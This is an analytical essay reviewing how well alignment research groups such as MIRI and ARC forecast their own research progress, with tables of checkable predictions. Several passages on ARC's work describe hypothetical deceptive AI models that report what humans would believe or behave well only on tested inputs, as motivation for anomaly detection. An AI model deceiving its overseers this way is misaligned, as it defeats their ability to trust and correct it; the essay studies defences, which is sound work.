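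That expectation is also a forecast, and there is little public evidence about it. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, came to the opposite view. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and that he had the impression this slows it down significantly. He had just lost his job at MIRI and was asking readers to fund more open work, so he had a financial interest in this view. But he had also worked under the policy, which few of its critics have done.

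### "Largely failed"

MIRI's early reports on the research were fairly positive. In *2018 in review*, it wrote that the research had "continued apace". In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results so far. A year later, in an update by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, MIRI (2020) reported "limited progress" and left the assessment to Soares.

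Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main effort. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the subject was just that hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

So "failed" means that MIRI lost hope in the work, not that a theorem was refuted or a milestone missed. Soares wrote that MIRI gave up partly because the work seemed too slow given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment is. He did not say how much of this was due to slow research and how much to AGI seeming nearer, which is the same ambiguity as in the fall in Wentworth's odds.

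His verdict was also narrower than MIRI's later accounts of it. He was describing the search for foundations that did not rely on gradient descent, and he didn't separately grade the work on transparent cognition or the experiments on deeper alignment problems. When MIRI summarised the update on LessWrong, it applied "largely failed" to the new research directions as a whole, and in 2024 it applied the phrase to the entire research push. Broadening the admission in this way is not what one would expect from an organisation protecting its image.

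MIRI described the result more gently in its newsletter than in the full update. It told subscribers that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected", was scaling the work back and was looking for approaches with better odds. Someone who read only the newsletter would have thought the programme was behind schedule, not that MIRI's leaders had given up on it as their main bet. This was hardly concealment, since the newsletter pointed readers to the full update. Unlike the update's blunter wording, "than we expected" compares the result with a forecast, so MIRI's leaders evidently had some expectation about how much concrete progress there would be, though they hadn't told the public what it was.

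MIRI had enough money to skip its winter fundraiser, and it made changes at once. Some staff left the project, some moved to different experiments, and others tried to save it, because many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it. MIRI said it might host many different approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry theories and insights from the 2017 work into later plans "in a different form". Because it mentioned the last option only as a possibility and did not name the insights, an outsider cannot tell whether any of them survived.

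None of this was a verdict on agent foundations. The two programmes are easy to mix up because Soares had presented the new directions as another angle on the same sort of problem. But in the 2020 update MIRI picked out two pieces of recent theory as its most interesting public work of the year:

- Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents that doesn't take the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as given. The boundary depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation.
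- Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. Any real AI is in that position, since the world is too complicated for it to hold a complete model.

### From research to policy

For the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and supported both the 2017 programme and agent foundations on a smaller scale. It found no plan it was willing to commit to. In its January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

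Bourgon repeated Soares's words from 2020 without softening them and extended the pessimism to the whole field. He wrote that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress on aligning smarter-than-human systems relative to what was needed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than they expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributed the change to the same two shifts, less hope for solving alignment in time and relatively more for an international agreement. One person at MIRI disagreed in a note to the strategy update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

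The same update reports a poll from autumn 2023 in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long AGI would take to arrive. The median was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52. The poll took its definition of AGI from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, so the estimates can eventually be checked. They concern the AI industry, not MIRI's own research.

The agent foundations team continued for about three and a half years after the 2017 programme ended. In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team and MIRI would be "parting ways" at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. A few weeks later,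 Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

Even then, MIRI did not call agent foundations a failure. It praised the team's work as "stellar", and an employee answering questions under the announcement said that he was personally glad the research existed, but that the leadership did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. Soares had used nearly the same criterion in 2020, when he called the other programme largely failed. By that standard agent foundations had also failed, at least as a bet for MIRI. MIRI may have chosen different wording partly out of courtesy to departing colleagues, but the wording may also reflect a real difference, since the team left behind published ideas that other people can use. A reader asked for a postmortem on the agent foundations work, but the employee's replies did not amount to one.

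The research continued outside MIRI, where Demski planned to keep working on what he calls tiling agents, the question of when an AI that can rewrite itself or build a smarter successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. MIRI kept doing a little alignment research. In December 2024 one of its communications staff, replying to a post by Roko, described the amount as "much less than before", and a year later MIRI (2025) called it "a small amount". When MIRI announced large new donations in June 2026, it said only that its strategy had changed significantly since 2019.

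### Was MIRI calibrated?

In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked which past projects had succeeded, which had failed and what this implied about future ones. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that when people at MIRI give a project an "X% chance of working out", they seem to be "actually pretty calibrated".

That could be true even if most of the projects failed, as long as their stated chances of success were low. But the employee didn't list the projects with their stated chances and results. Without such a list, the claim is weak evidence, even if it is sincere.

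It is also unclear what such a list would contain. The same employee said that a large research push "of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had led to essentially nothing. MIRI's leaders had already turned away from the 2017 research directions by December 2020, so the dates fit that work badly. The employee may have misremembered or may have meant the last stage of that work. If the push was a separate project, an outsider counting MIRI's bets from its strategy updates would have missed it.

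MIRI has acknowledged that its 2017 programme failed, but the forecast still can't be scored because nobody published the probability of success that Soares gave it. If he privately gave it a 20% chance of success by the end of 2020, he thought failure was 80% likely, and the failure would add 0.04 to the sum behind his Brier score. If he gave it 70%, the failure would add 0.49 and be some evidence of overconfidence. His public statements are consistent with either number, so MIRI's candid admission is almost no help in judging how well it forecasts.

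MIRI could have published forecasts while keeping its research private. It could have written down a milestone privately, then published its probability of reaching the milestone by a given date, along with a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code that would later prove nobody had altered it. A trusted outsider could then have graded the result without revealing any of the mathematics. This would have taken time, and it would have made researchers think about how their work looked to others, which Soares wanted to spare them.

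Deconfusion is also hard to specify in advance. Soares wrote that MIRI did not yet know how to name the alignment problem precisely, and it's difficult to set criteria for judging an answer when the question is still unclear. But the new directions involved building software, and Soares told potential recruits that the work increasingly gave clear feedback, such as whether a program passed its automatic checks or whether a proof existed. MIRI could fairly easily have written down milestones of that sort.

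## What did the Alignment Research Center expect from its work on latent knowledge and heuristic explanations?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), mentions its reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. MIRI published no odds for its 2017 programme. ARC's researchers have put a few numbers on theirs, and since 2025 they have also had a target that outsiders can test on a computer. (ARC once housed a separate group that evaluated AI models. That group is now the independent organisation METR, and its work has no bearing on these forecasts.)

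### Getting a model to report what it knows

The first big problem ARC worked on was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make predictions but does not report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good.

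ARC often uses the example of a diamond in a vault. One plan locks the door so that the diamond stays on camera. Another lets a thief take the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. Both plans produce the same footage, but a model that correctly predicts the footage from the second plan must somehow represent the photograph, so it already contains the information that would expose that plan. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report that information.

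The obvious method is to ask the model questions and reward correct answers, but people can only reward answers that look correct to them. A model that reports what a human would conclude from the footage therefore gets as much reward in training as one that reports what really happened. The two models' answers differ only when the footage misleads the human.

ARC did not forecast when it would solve ELK. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, it called the problem central to alignment and described its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of the difficulty. Christiano said in the abstract for one of his talks, included in Gerlach's notice *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that eliciting latent knowledge "would go much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI". He gave no date and described only what would follow from success, so ARC's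 failure to solve ELK can't prove him wrong.

In early 2022, ARC announced in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it would pay $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that could handle the counterexamples it already knew about. Its ultimate aim was a strategy for which its researchers could think of no counterexample. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It then kept looking for a solution. This was not a missed forecast, because ARC had not predicted that the contest would produce one.

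### Estimating without proof or sampling

In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a new approach to the problem. When a model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, the normal reason is that the diamond is there. Researchers would first explain the model's prediction in these normal cases, then raise an alarm whenever it predicted the same footage for a different reason.

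This requires a definition of "explanation" that a computer can use. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, which mathematicians use to estimate things they can't prove. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. But a number near one million has about a 1 in 14 chance of being prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, about one in 190 numbers of that size would begin a twin pair. Making the same estimate for ever larger numbers and adding up the results gives infinitely many pairs.

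Accounting for connections between the two events can improve the estimate. For example, if n is odd, then n + 2 is odd too. Including all such connections raises the estimate by about a third. The method doesn't require proving the conjecture or counting a sample of twin primes.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), ARC tried to turn this style of reasoning into formal rules. ARC called the task an open problem central to its approach to ELK.

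*ARC progress update* (Neyman, 2025) gives an example of how this might help with AI. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Finding this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition's probability separately would take only about a million.

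### The forecasts

ARC's most checkable statements are these:

| Stated | Forecast | Due | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | "Significant progress" on defining explanations | Mid-2023 | Too vague to score |
| Late 2022 | "Significant progress" on checking whether an explanation accounts for a particular output | Mid-2023 | Too vague to score, but probably missed |
| By January 2025 | 10–20% that the ambitious plans succeed, as a former employee recalled | No date | Unresolved |
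| Late 2025 | Three new results, which ARC hoped to have ready "in the coming months" | About mid-2026 | Mostly met |
| Mid-2026 | About 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals | Before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete | Unresolved |
| Mid-2026 | "Less than 50-50" that finding explanations is feasible | No date | Unresolved |
| Mid-2026 | If ARC's bet fails, a "significant probability" of finding out within 6–12 months | Early to mid-2027 | Not yet due |

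No forecast with a number attached has come due, so ARC has no calibration record yet.

The two oldest forecasts come from ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, in which Christiano split the plan for ELK into three tasks. ARC had to define explanations formally, find them for important behaviours, and check whether a particular output happened because of a given explanation. He expected significant progress on the first and third tasks within six months. He had no simple reason to think finding explanations was feasible, so he called it the main technical risk and planned to give it about 30% of ARC's effort.

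Christiano seems to have been right about the main risk. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which he wrote on his return as executive director, he still treated the search for explanations as the riskier of ARC's two big bets. (The other is that good explanations exist at all, which he thought very likely.)

But he was probably too optimistic about the other two tasks. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that attempts at a formal language for heuristic arguments hadn't gotten very far and that ARC had put the project "on the back-burner". The checking task was even further behind. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote that nobody had managed to turn the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work.

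If nobody could state the checking problem precisely three years after the mid-2023 deadline, it is hard to believe that ARC made "significant progress" on it in the first six months, as Christiano had forecast. This doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because he did not say what would count as significant progress, and a useful partial definition might have. Neyman, Winer and Christiano do not assess the forecast in the accounts they wrote in 2025 and 2026.

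Christiano also wrote that if a decisive solution to alignment were "clearly impossible", ARC should change how it does research, and that this would push it strongly toward more empirical work. This is a weak stopping rule, because years of slow progress would not show that a solution is impossible. He added that decisive solutions accounted for only a minority of ARC's expected impact. Even if the search for explanations failed in general, ARC might still produce practical algorithms or a precise goal for interpretability researchers. ARC had therefore allowed for more limited results before it later settled for them.

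### From language models to small networks

By 2024, explanations had become the centre of the agenda. Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) presented ARC's papers as parts of one plan, in which the same explanations would serve several purposes. These included raising an alarm when a model produced an output for unusual reasons, and estimating how often a model will do something so rare that it may never show up in testing (low probability estimation).

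ARC had already tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers, as Hilton (2025) described in *Low probability estimation*. In his own *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi reported that ARC's method, which was loosely based on presuming independence, did worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling is a standard technique in which researchers deliberately pick inputs likely to trigger the rare event, then correct for that choice. Matolcsi liked the paper but called it a negative result for ARC's methods.

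He left ARC because he had come to doubt that the agenda could work. He had volunteered to explain it to the public, but kept putting this off because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu. He thought this difficulty was a big part of why ARC had published so little about its plans. If a full-time researcher at ARC couldn't restate the plan after a year, outsiders had little chance of judging the agenda's progress.

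Matolcsi's biggest worry was that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text, and ARC's method would have to treat this as a brute fact. But if the method also treated "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it would be useless, because a deceptive model would fit that description too. Matolcsi thought ARC had no good way to distinguish the two cases. He noticed that the team often postponed its hardest questions until it had solved this problem, and he expected the project to fail because it wouldn't solve it.

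The alarm has a similar problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagined a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and an AI that fights them off with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training, so the alarm might go off. His colleagues agreed there would be some false alarms but expected them mostly in outlandish cases. Matolcsi thought a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. He also doubted that the disagreement meant much, because nobody had an actual algorithm to discuss.

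Another objection concerned ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical truth has a reasonably short heuristic explanation. The Hadamard conjecture is a simple statement about grids of +1s and −1s that most mathematicians expect to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi wrote that ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture was false or had a simple explanation everyone had missed. He called this "an awkward thing to be a foundation belief in an alignment agenda".

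ARC had supported Matolcsi while he wrote his critical posts, and ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommended them. In the comments, an ARC researcher basically agreed that the plan was daunting, but thought a more modest goal, a framework that works convincingly on neural networks, would be valuable in itself. The researcher first hoped to reach that goal without dealing with brute facts. After discussing it with others, they conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" that no realistic application to alignment could avoid them. They said ARC would still work on explanations first, but that it seemed worth working on both problems in parallel to some extent.

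### Beating sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more specific goal: to estimate a network's average output at least as well as one can by running it on random inputs. Neyman wrote that ARC had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress", and that it was now making progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. The new benchmark makes that claim more credible for 2025, but without an earlier benchmark, the comparison with previous years rests on his impression.

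ARC calls its main conjecture the matching sampling principle. Suppose a network's output has variance σ² over random inputs. Someone who runs the network on n random inputs and averages the results will have an expected squared error of

σ²/n

According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator that takes about as much computing time as those n runs and has an expected squared error no larger than σ²/n. The estimator may use an explanation of the network that isn't much longer than the list of the network's parameters. In the first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring one explanation to serve for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

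The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it works from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, a rough analysis of its structure gives an average of 0.5, and the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs and keep 0.5 for the rest, unless it had an explanation of why they should also give 1. ARC wants this because a deceptive AI might behave well on every input that anyone tests.

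Outsiders can check much of this. They can give ARC's algorithm and plain sampling the same computing time and see which has the smaller error. ARC has launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms. Mathematicians outside ARC can also work on the underlying conjectures, as John Dunbar does in a paper listed in *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of the agenda.

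Part of the principle is still hard to check because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". If someone found a type of network where every known mechanistic method did worse than sampling, ARC could claim that a better mechanistic method exists, which would be hard to disprove.

Neyman reported three main results in late 2025:

- ARC had an algorithm that competed with sampling on a geometry problem: how likely a random point is to lie on the right side of every one of a set of random planes.
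- It believed it had one for multilayer perceptrons (a simple kind of neural network) with random weights, though it was still checking the proof.
- It had made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

He hoped to have the results ready to publish in the coming months. ARC has since published methods that cover a family of problems like the geometry one, and its public contest is about the algorithms for random networks. Together these account for at least two of the three results, so the forecast mostly came true.

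But a random network has learned nothing, so it has no learned structure to explain. ARC's algorithms for the first two problems don't use explanations. These results are progress on estimation, but they are weak evidence about whether ARC can find explanations for trained networks, which Christiano identified in 2022 as the main risk. On that question, Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag", but he didn't say how long the failure would have to continue.

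Asked about ARC's focus in the comments on his 2026 post, Christiano said that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks. He said that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, would be "a huge milestone". One of these networks has only 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. A reader replied that their own tool had already explained several AlgZoo models exactly, but they were keeping the code private, so the claim is hard to check.

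ARC's researchers have presented each change of goal as progress or as work on a subproblem, not as a retreat. That is fair for the move from ELK to explanations, since ARC announced explanations as a route to ELK from the start. It is only partly fair for the move to sampling. ARC went from language models to random networks, which are much easier, and has also given lower priority to the alarm that was supposed to solve ELK. But the standard for success became stricter and easier for others to apply.

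In 2026, Christiano returned to Matolcsi's posts and acknowledged that the changes made the agenda look "a lot more ambitious". ARC no longer accepts brute facts about a network's computation, only about the data it receives from outside. For example, ARC should be able to work out from a chess program's structure how much losing its queen hurts its chances, more accurately than by playing out many games. Christiano pointed out that if ARC fails at this, it won't be able to blame brute facts. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond, so it is unclear whether the new approach would have changed his mind.

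### A 10% chance

Christiano gave clearer resolution criteria for his estimate of about 10% than Wentworth or MIRI gave for any of their forecasts. In a footnote, he defined success as finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, making this work for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Graders would know roughly what to look for, though they could still disagree about what counts as "efficiently".

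The 10% forecast also depends on timing, because ARC has to succeed before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Suppose "very likely" means a 90% chance that good explanations exist, and "less than 50-50" means a 40% chance that finding them is feasible. The chance of both is then 36%, so to get down to 10%, Christiano would have to think ARC has only about a 28% chance of finishing in time even if both are true. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that he could be right about the mathematics and still expect ARC to fail.

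Matolcsi recalled that ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at about 0%. If ARC fails, that will be only weak evidence for Matolcsi's estimate, favouring it by about 1.1 to 1, because Christiano gave failure a 90% chance and Matolcsi gave it nearly 100%. A failure would also add only 0.01 to the sum of squared errors used to calculate Christiano's Brier score. A success would be strong evidence against Matolcsi's estimate.

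Matolcsi's number is also partly a judgment about whether he should work at ARC. He admitted that it might sound overconfident, but explained that the stakes were so high that any larger number would have obliged him to work there, so he went with his inside view. Selection probably makes estimates from ARC's staff more optimistic. Matolcsi thought his former colleagues would do something else if they were as pessimistic as he was, so those who stay are likely to be more hopeful about the work.

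Christiano cited one older prediction of his own, his best guess about what transformative AI would look like, published in 2016. Ten years later he called it "a good description of 2026", though he thought he had underrated the importance of scientific understanding. In the passage he quoted, he had called it "plausible" that a large neural network could replicate fast human thinking. That prediction was about AI rather than his own research, and although it looks prescient, "plausible" is too vague to score.

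Christiano's forecast about how soon ARC might discover that it has failed will be more useful. If "significant probability" means 30% to 50%, and ARC has a 90% chance of failing, then there is a 27% to 45% chance that ARC will know by about August 2027 that its bet has failed. Christiano also said that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as the training process. He set no date for applying that test, so ARC could still be working on the same bet in August 2027 without breaking a promise.

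## What did other theoretical agendas and time-limited programmes predict?

Christiano gave a numerical probability that ARC would succeed and said what would count as success. Steven Byrnes and Vanessa Kosoy have also reported on their research for years, but have mostly expressed their confidence in words rather than numbers. They have given dates for things that are easier to control than a discovery, such as starting work on the next problem, writing a paper or holding a training programme.

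Byrnes works on aligning AI that would learn the way a human brain does. *My AGI safety research—2024 review, '25 plans* (Byrnes, 2024) sets out plans for 2025, and *My AGI safety research—2025 review, '26 plans* (Byrnes, 2025) reports the results. In her learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy is trying to build a general mathematical theory of agents out of the theory of machine learning. She first described the agenda in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023). Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022 to explain how training gives people and AI systems their values.

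The table lists the statements by Byrnes and Kosoy that come closest to being checkable.

| Statement | Made | Due | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes will "most likely" start 2025 with the big picture of AI safety | December 2024 | Early 2025 | Met | Byrnes |
| He will then "probably" go back to neuroscience | December 2024 | No date | Partly met in 2025 | Inferred from his next review |
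| He will "probably" turn some blog posts into a journal paper | December 2024 | Spring 2025 | Probably missed | Inferred from his next review |
| Today's way of training language models will level off before it leads to AGI | December 2024, repeated in 2025 | No date | Unresolved | Byrnes: not yet |
| He will solve alignment for brain-like AGI, prove that it has no solution, or make progress toward either | December 2025 | End of 2026 | Not yet due, and very hard to miss | |
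| Kosoy is "fairly optimistic" that her agenda leads to a solution | 2023 | No date | Unresolved | |
| "Multiple decades" remain before AI poses existential risks | December 2023 | 2040s at the earliest | Unresolved | |
| Two papers are "upcoming" | About the end of 2024 | No date | Met by June 2025 | Anyone can check |
| Kosoy plans a mentorship programme for two to four people | February 2025 | 31 May to 31 August 2025 | Did not take place, for lack of money | Kosoy |

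None of the nine has a numerical probability, so no Brier score is possible.

### Brain-like AI, year by year

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the learning algorithm of the human cortex, and that this will lead to AGI. Such an AI would learn by reinforcement. Its designers would write a reward function, code that scores what happens, and the AI would gradually come to want the things that led to high scores. Byrnes thinks inborn drives such as hunger, pain and the social instincts serve as the reward function in people. He imagines that future developers won't know what reward function to write, and he wants them to find a literature that tells them.

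At the end of 2022 he therefore planned to find out how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion. He had good reason to expect an answer, because the brain already contains one. He would invent theories of how an instinct might work, match them to what he read about the relevant parts of the brain, and find experiments to settle whatever remained open. He suspected the experiments would be the main obstacle, since scientists can't do the necessary ones on humans. After half a year of mostly reading, he still didn't know how the instincts worked. He had set no date for finding out, so nobody can say whether the later result came early or late.

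The main difficulty was that the brain's learned concepts come without labels. Suppose someone hears that Xiu thinks they are cute. The cortex represents this news as a pattern of activity that it learned from scratch. An inborn circuit elsewhere in the brain must detect that pattern and trigger pleasure, although the genes that built the circuit contain no information about Xiu.

Byrnes skipped his review for 2023, but in the 2024 review he reported that he now had an answer in outline. He had long suspected that the brain briefly simulates other people's feelings and that these simulations trigger the instincts. In late 2023 he found a specific instinct to work this out on, a drive to feel liked or admired, and by the end of 2024 he had published a sketch that also covered compassion and spite. He called it a "banner year", although he admitted that many details were hazy. This was his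 own assessment of an incomplete hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence of success than a proof or an experiment would be.

He then planned to ask what this meant for AI: what a reward function for brain-like AGI should look like, and how to train and test the AI. He spent 2025 on these questions, but in the 2025 review he compared the work to wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscience had been easier because there was plenty of evidence and every question about the brain has an answer, whereas brain-like AGI does not exist yet and its alignment problem may have no solution.

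Since at least 2022 Byrnes has had two ideas for a solution. One is to give the AI a particular desire directly, such as wanting to follow the law. The other is to write something like human social instincts into its reward function, since at least a few people with those instincts turn out wise and kind. At the end of 2025 he thought that both had "severe issues" that might not be solvable. A desire given directly may not survive as the AI keeps learning and meets situations and ideas that it never met in training. Human instincts may have good effects only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives in a society where nobody is much more powerful than everybody else, and an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its neighbours would not meet those conditions.

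This assessment is candid, but Byrnes had not published odds for either idea, so it doesn't show whether he had been overconfident. He also gives no number for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Instead he compares the situation to the point three quarters of the way through a film when the hero has lost all his powers and the audience can't see how the scriptwriters will get him out of trouble.

In 2025, Byrnes kept a growing list of things he had learned since 2024 to boost his morale, and it became long. Such a list grows whether the research is approaching a solution or ruling one out, so it can't replace milestones.

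His smaller plans had mixed results. He wrote three more posts on social instincts, but the rest of his neuroscience work stayed on hold, and he published part of his to-do list in case readers wanted to take something over. The 2025 review does not mention the journal paper he had expected to write in the spring. It says he turned his introductory blog series into a 200-page PDF for a preprint server because people had told him they couldn't cite blog posts. The PDF partly serves the same purpose as the journal paper, but it is not peer-reviewed.

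He also meant to write about a world with several competing AGIs, including whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. He had hoped to return to that question since publishing a post on it in 2022, but in 2025 he ended up with a pile of notes and "much lingering confusion". By then he had come to expect a single dominant AI, which made the question seem less important, so he gave up for the time being. He apologised to his readers and acknowledged that he had got stuck as well as changed his view.

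Byrnes's plan for 2026 is the same as for 2025. He wants to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or prove that it has no solution, or at least make progress toward either. Finding a promising idea and finding a fatal flaw in it a month later would both count as progress, so he could miss this goal only by learning nothing all year. The parts of the plan are easier to check. Byrnes wrote that it would include pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for reward functions and training environments. One of his next steps is to work out what would happen if an AGI had something like human social instincts. By the end of December 2026, it should be clear whether he has published an answer.

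Much of the value of this work depends on a forecast about the AI industry. At the end of 2024 Byrnes guessed that the training methods of that year would plateau before they produced transformative AI. He conceded that they hadn't plateaued yet and added, "But any day now, right?" A year later he repeated the joke word for word, but his forecast had changed. It now covered all training methods like those used for large language models, and the level they would not reach was AGI as he defined it, a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. The new forecast is bolder because it includes more methods, but also safer because its definition of AGI is so demanding.

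Byrnes gives no date for the plateau, so ten more years of progress in language models would not refute him unless the models led to AGI in his sense. He presents the forecast as a guess. He also thinks his agenda is worth pursuing without it, because nobody knows for certain which type of algorithm will lead to AGI and far too few people are preparing for the type his agenda addresses.

In a January 2026 comment on Byrnes's 2024 review, Kosoy called his programme "potentially very useful" but did not expect it to produce an explicit representation of human values that someone could hard-code into an AI. This forecast will be hard to score because Byrnes could succeed by his own standard without proving her wrong. Kosoy wrote that he wants to reverse-engineer the human utility function, meaning what people ultimately value, but he is looking for the reward function, the inborn signals from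 which people learn what to value.

### Shard theory

According to shard theory, training builds the values of people and AI systems out of many shards, not around a single goal. A shard is an influence on an agent's decisions that becomes active in particular situations. For example, an AI trained on mazes where the exit is red and always in the right half might learn one shard for going right and another for going toward red things. In a new maze, it would then head for anything red it could see, and otherwise go right.

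The LessWrong user LawrenceC condensed shard theory into nine theses. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* revisits them now that AI models write out some of their reasoning, which gives readers a better, though imperfect, view of how the models reach decisions. One bold thesis is that people can reliably shape an AI's final values by changing its reward schedule. Another is that goal misgeneralization, which happens when an AI competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, is not a problem for alignment.

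The nine theses have no dates or probabilities, and phrases such as "well modeled" are open to interpretation. One critic complained that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis. A supporter replied to such doubts by arguing that the theory does rule things out. In experiments, people have followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory attributes this to the situations in which they learned to defer to others, and it implies that people are unlikely to become unusually obedient around chihuahuas. Almost every other theory of human behaviour makes the same safe prediction, so confirming it should not make anyone more confident in shard theory.

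A more important disagreement was about what happens to an AI's values as it becomes more capable. Some supporters hoped that an AI with many values would keep at least a few that were good for people, and that even a small share of its effort spent on those would be worth a great deal. Critics objected that the AI might rewrite itself to be more consistent and delete those values, as a person might delete a craving for junk food. Supporters replied that those values would lead the AI to resist deleting them, and that people usually keep a mixture of values too. Few people have ever been able to edit their own minds this way, so the human example can't settle the question.

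Turner moved from theory to experiments fairly soon. LessWrong's page on *Shard Theory* lists theoretical posts from July, August and October 2022, followed by a study of a maze-solving network from March 2023. Turner later explained that he had burned out before getting beyond the basics and felt he was failing to communicate his intuitions. He had also come to think further theory was less important until he had confirmed a basic suspicion, that real systems develop several shards for different situations.

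He took the maze experiments as evidence that agents consist of shards. He changed how he worked but did not retract this core idea. Finding several shards in a maze-solving network supports the idea, but it is very weak evidence that people can reliably shape the values of a powerful AI, which is the claim that would matter most for safety.

### Kosoy's plan without dates

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could describe and gives the simpler ones more weight. It then adjusts the weights as it observes things and chooses the actions with the best expected results. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists five problems that a better theory would have to solve:

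- No computer can run AIXI, and real agents have to work with limited computing power.
- AIXI does well on average over all possible worlds, which doesn't guarantee that it does well in the actual one.
- AIXI cares only about its own observations, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many people suffer from malaria.
- AIXI treats itself as the centre of the universe. It looks for simple descriptions of its own observations, whereas physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields.
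- AIXI is an ideal, so the theory doesn't explain how to recognise the imperfect agents that really exist or work out what they want.

The plan begins with "fairly good solutions" to these problems. Kosoy would then develop Physicalist Superimitation, her proposed method for making an AI learn its user's values and act on them. In 2023 it was still an informal idea. She planned to turn it first into a simplified mathematical model, then into a model realistic enough that people could conceivably build it if they had 100 years and nobody else was advancing AI, and finally into a version for the real world. Outsiders can use these stages to check her progress, but they can't tell whether she is late because the plan has no dates.

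They would also have trouble deciding when a solution is "fairly good". One example is the problem of doing well in the actual world. Learning theorists usually want a guarantee that an agent will eventually do almost as well as someone who knew the truth from the start. But suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never come back. In one possible world the left door leads to lasting reward and the right door to nothing, and in another the doors are reversed. No agent can be guaranteed to do well in both worlds, because it finds out which one it is in only after it has chosen.

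Even if an agent can't make irreversible mistakes, it may have to guess a password. An agent that tries the possibilities in turn needs about 524,000 attempts on average for a password of 20 binary digits, and about 550 billion for one of 40. The time to learn therefore grows far faster than the amount of information to be learned, so the kind of guarantee Kosoy wants does not hold.

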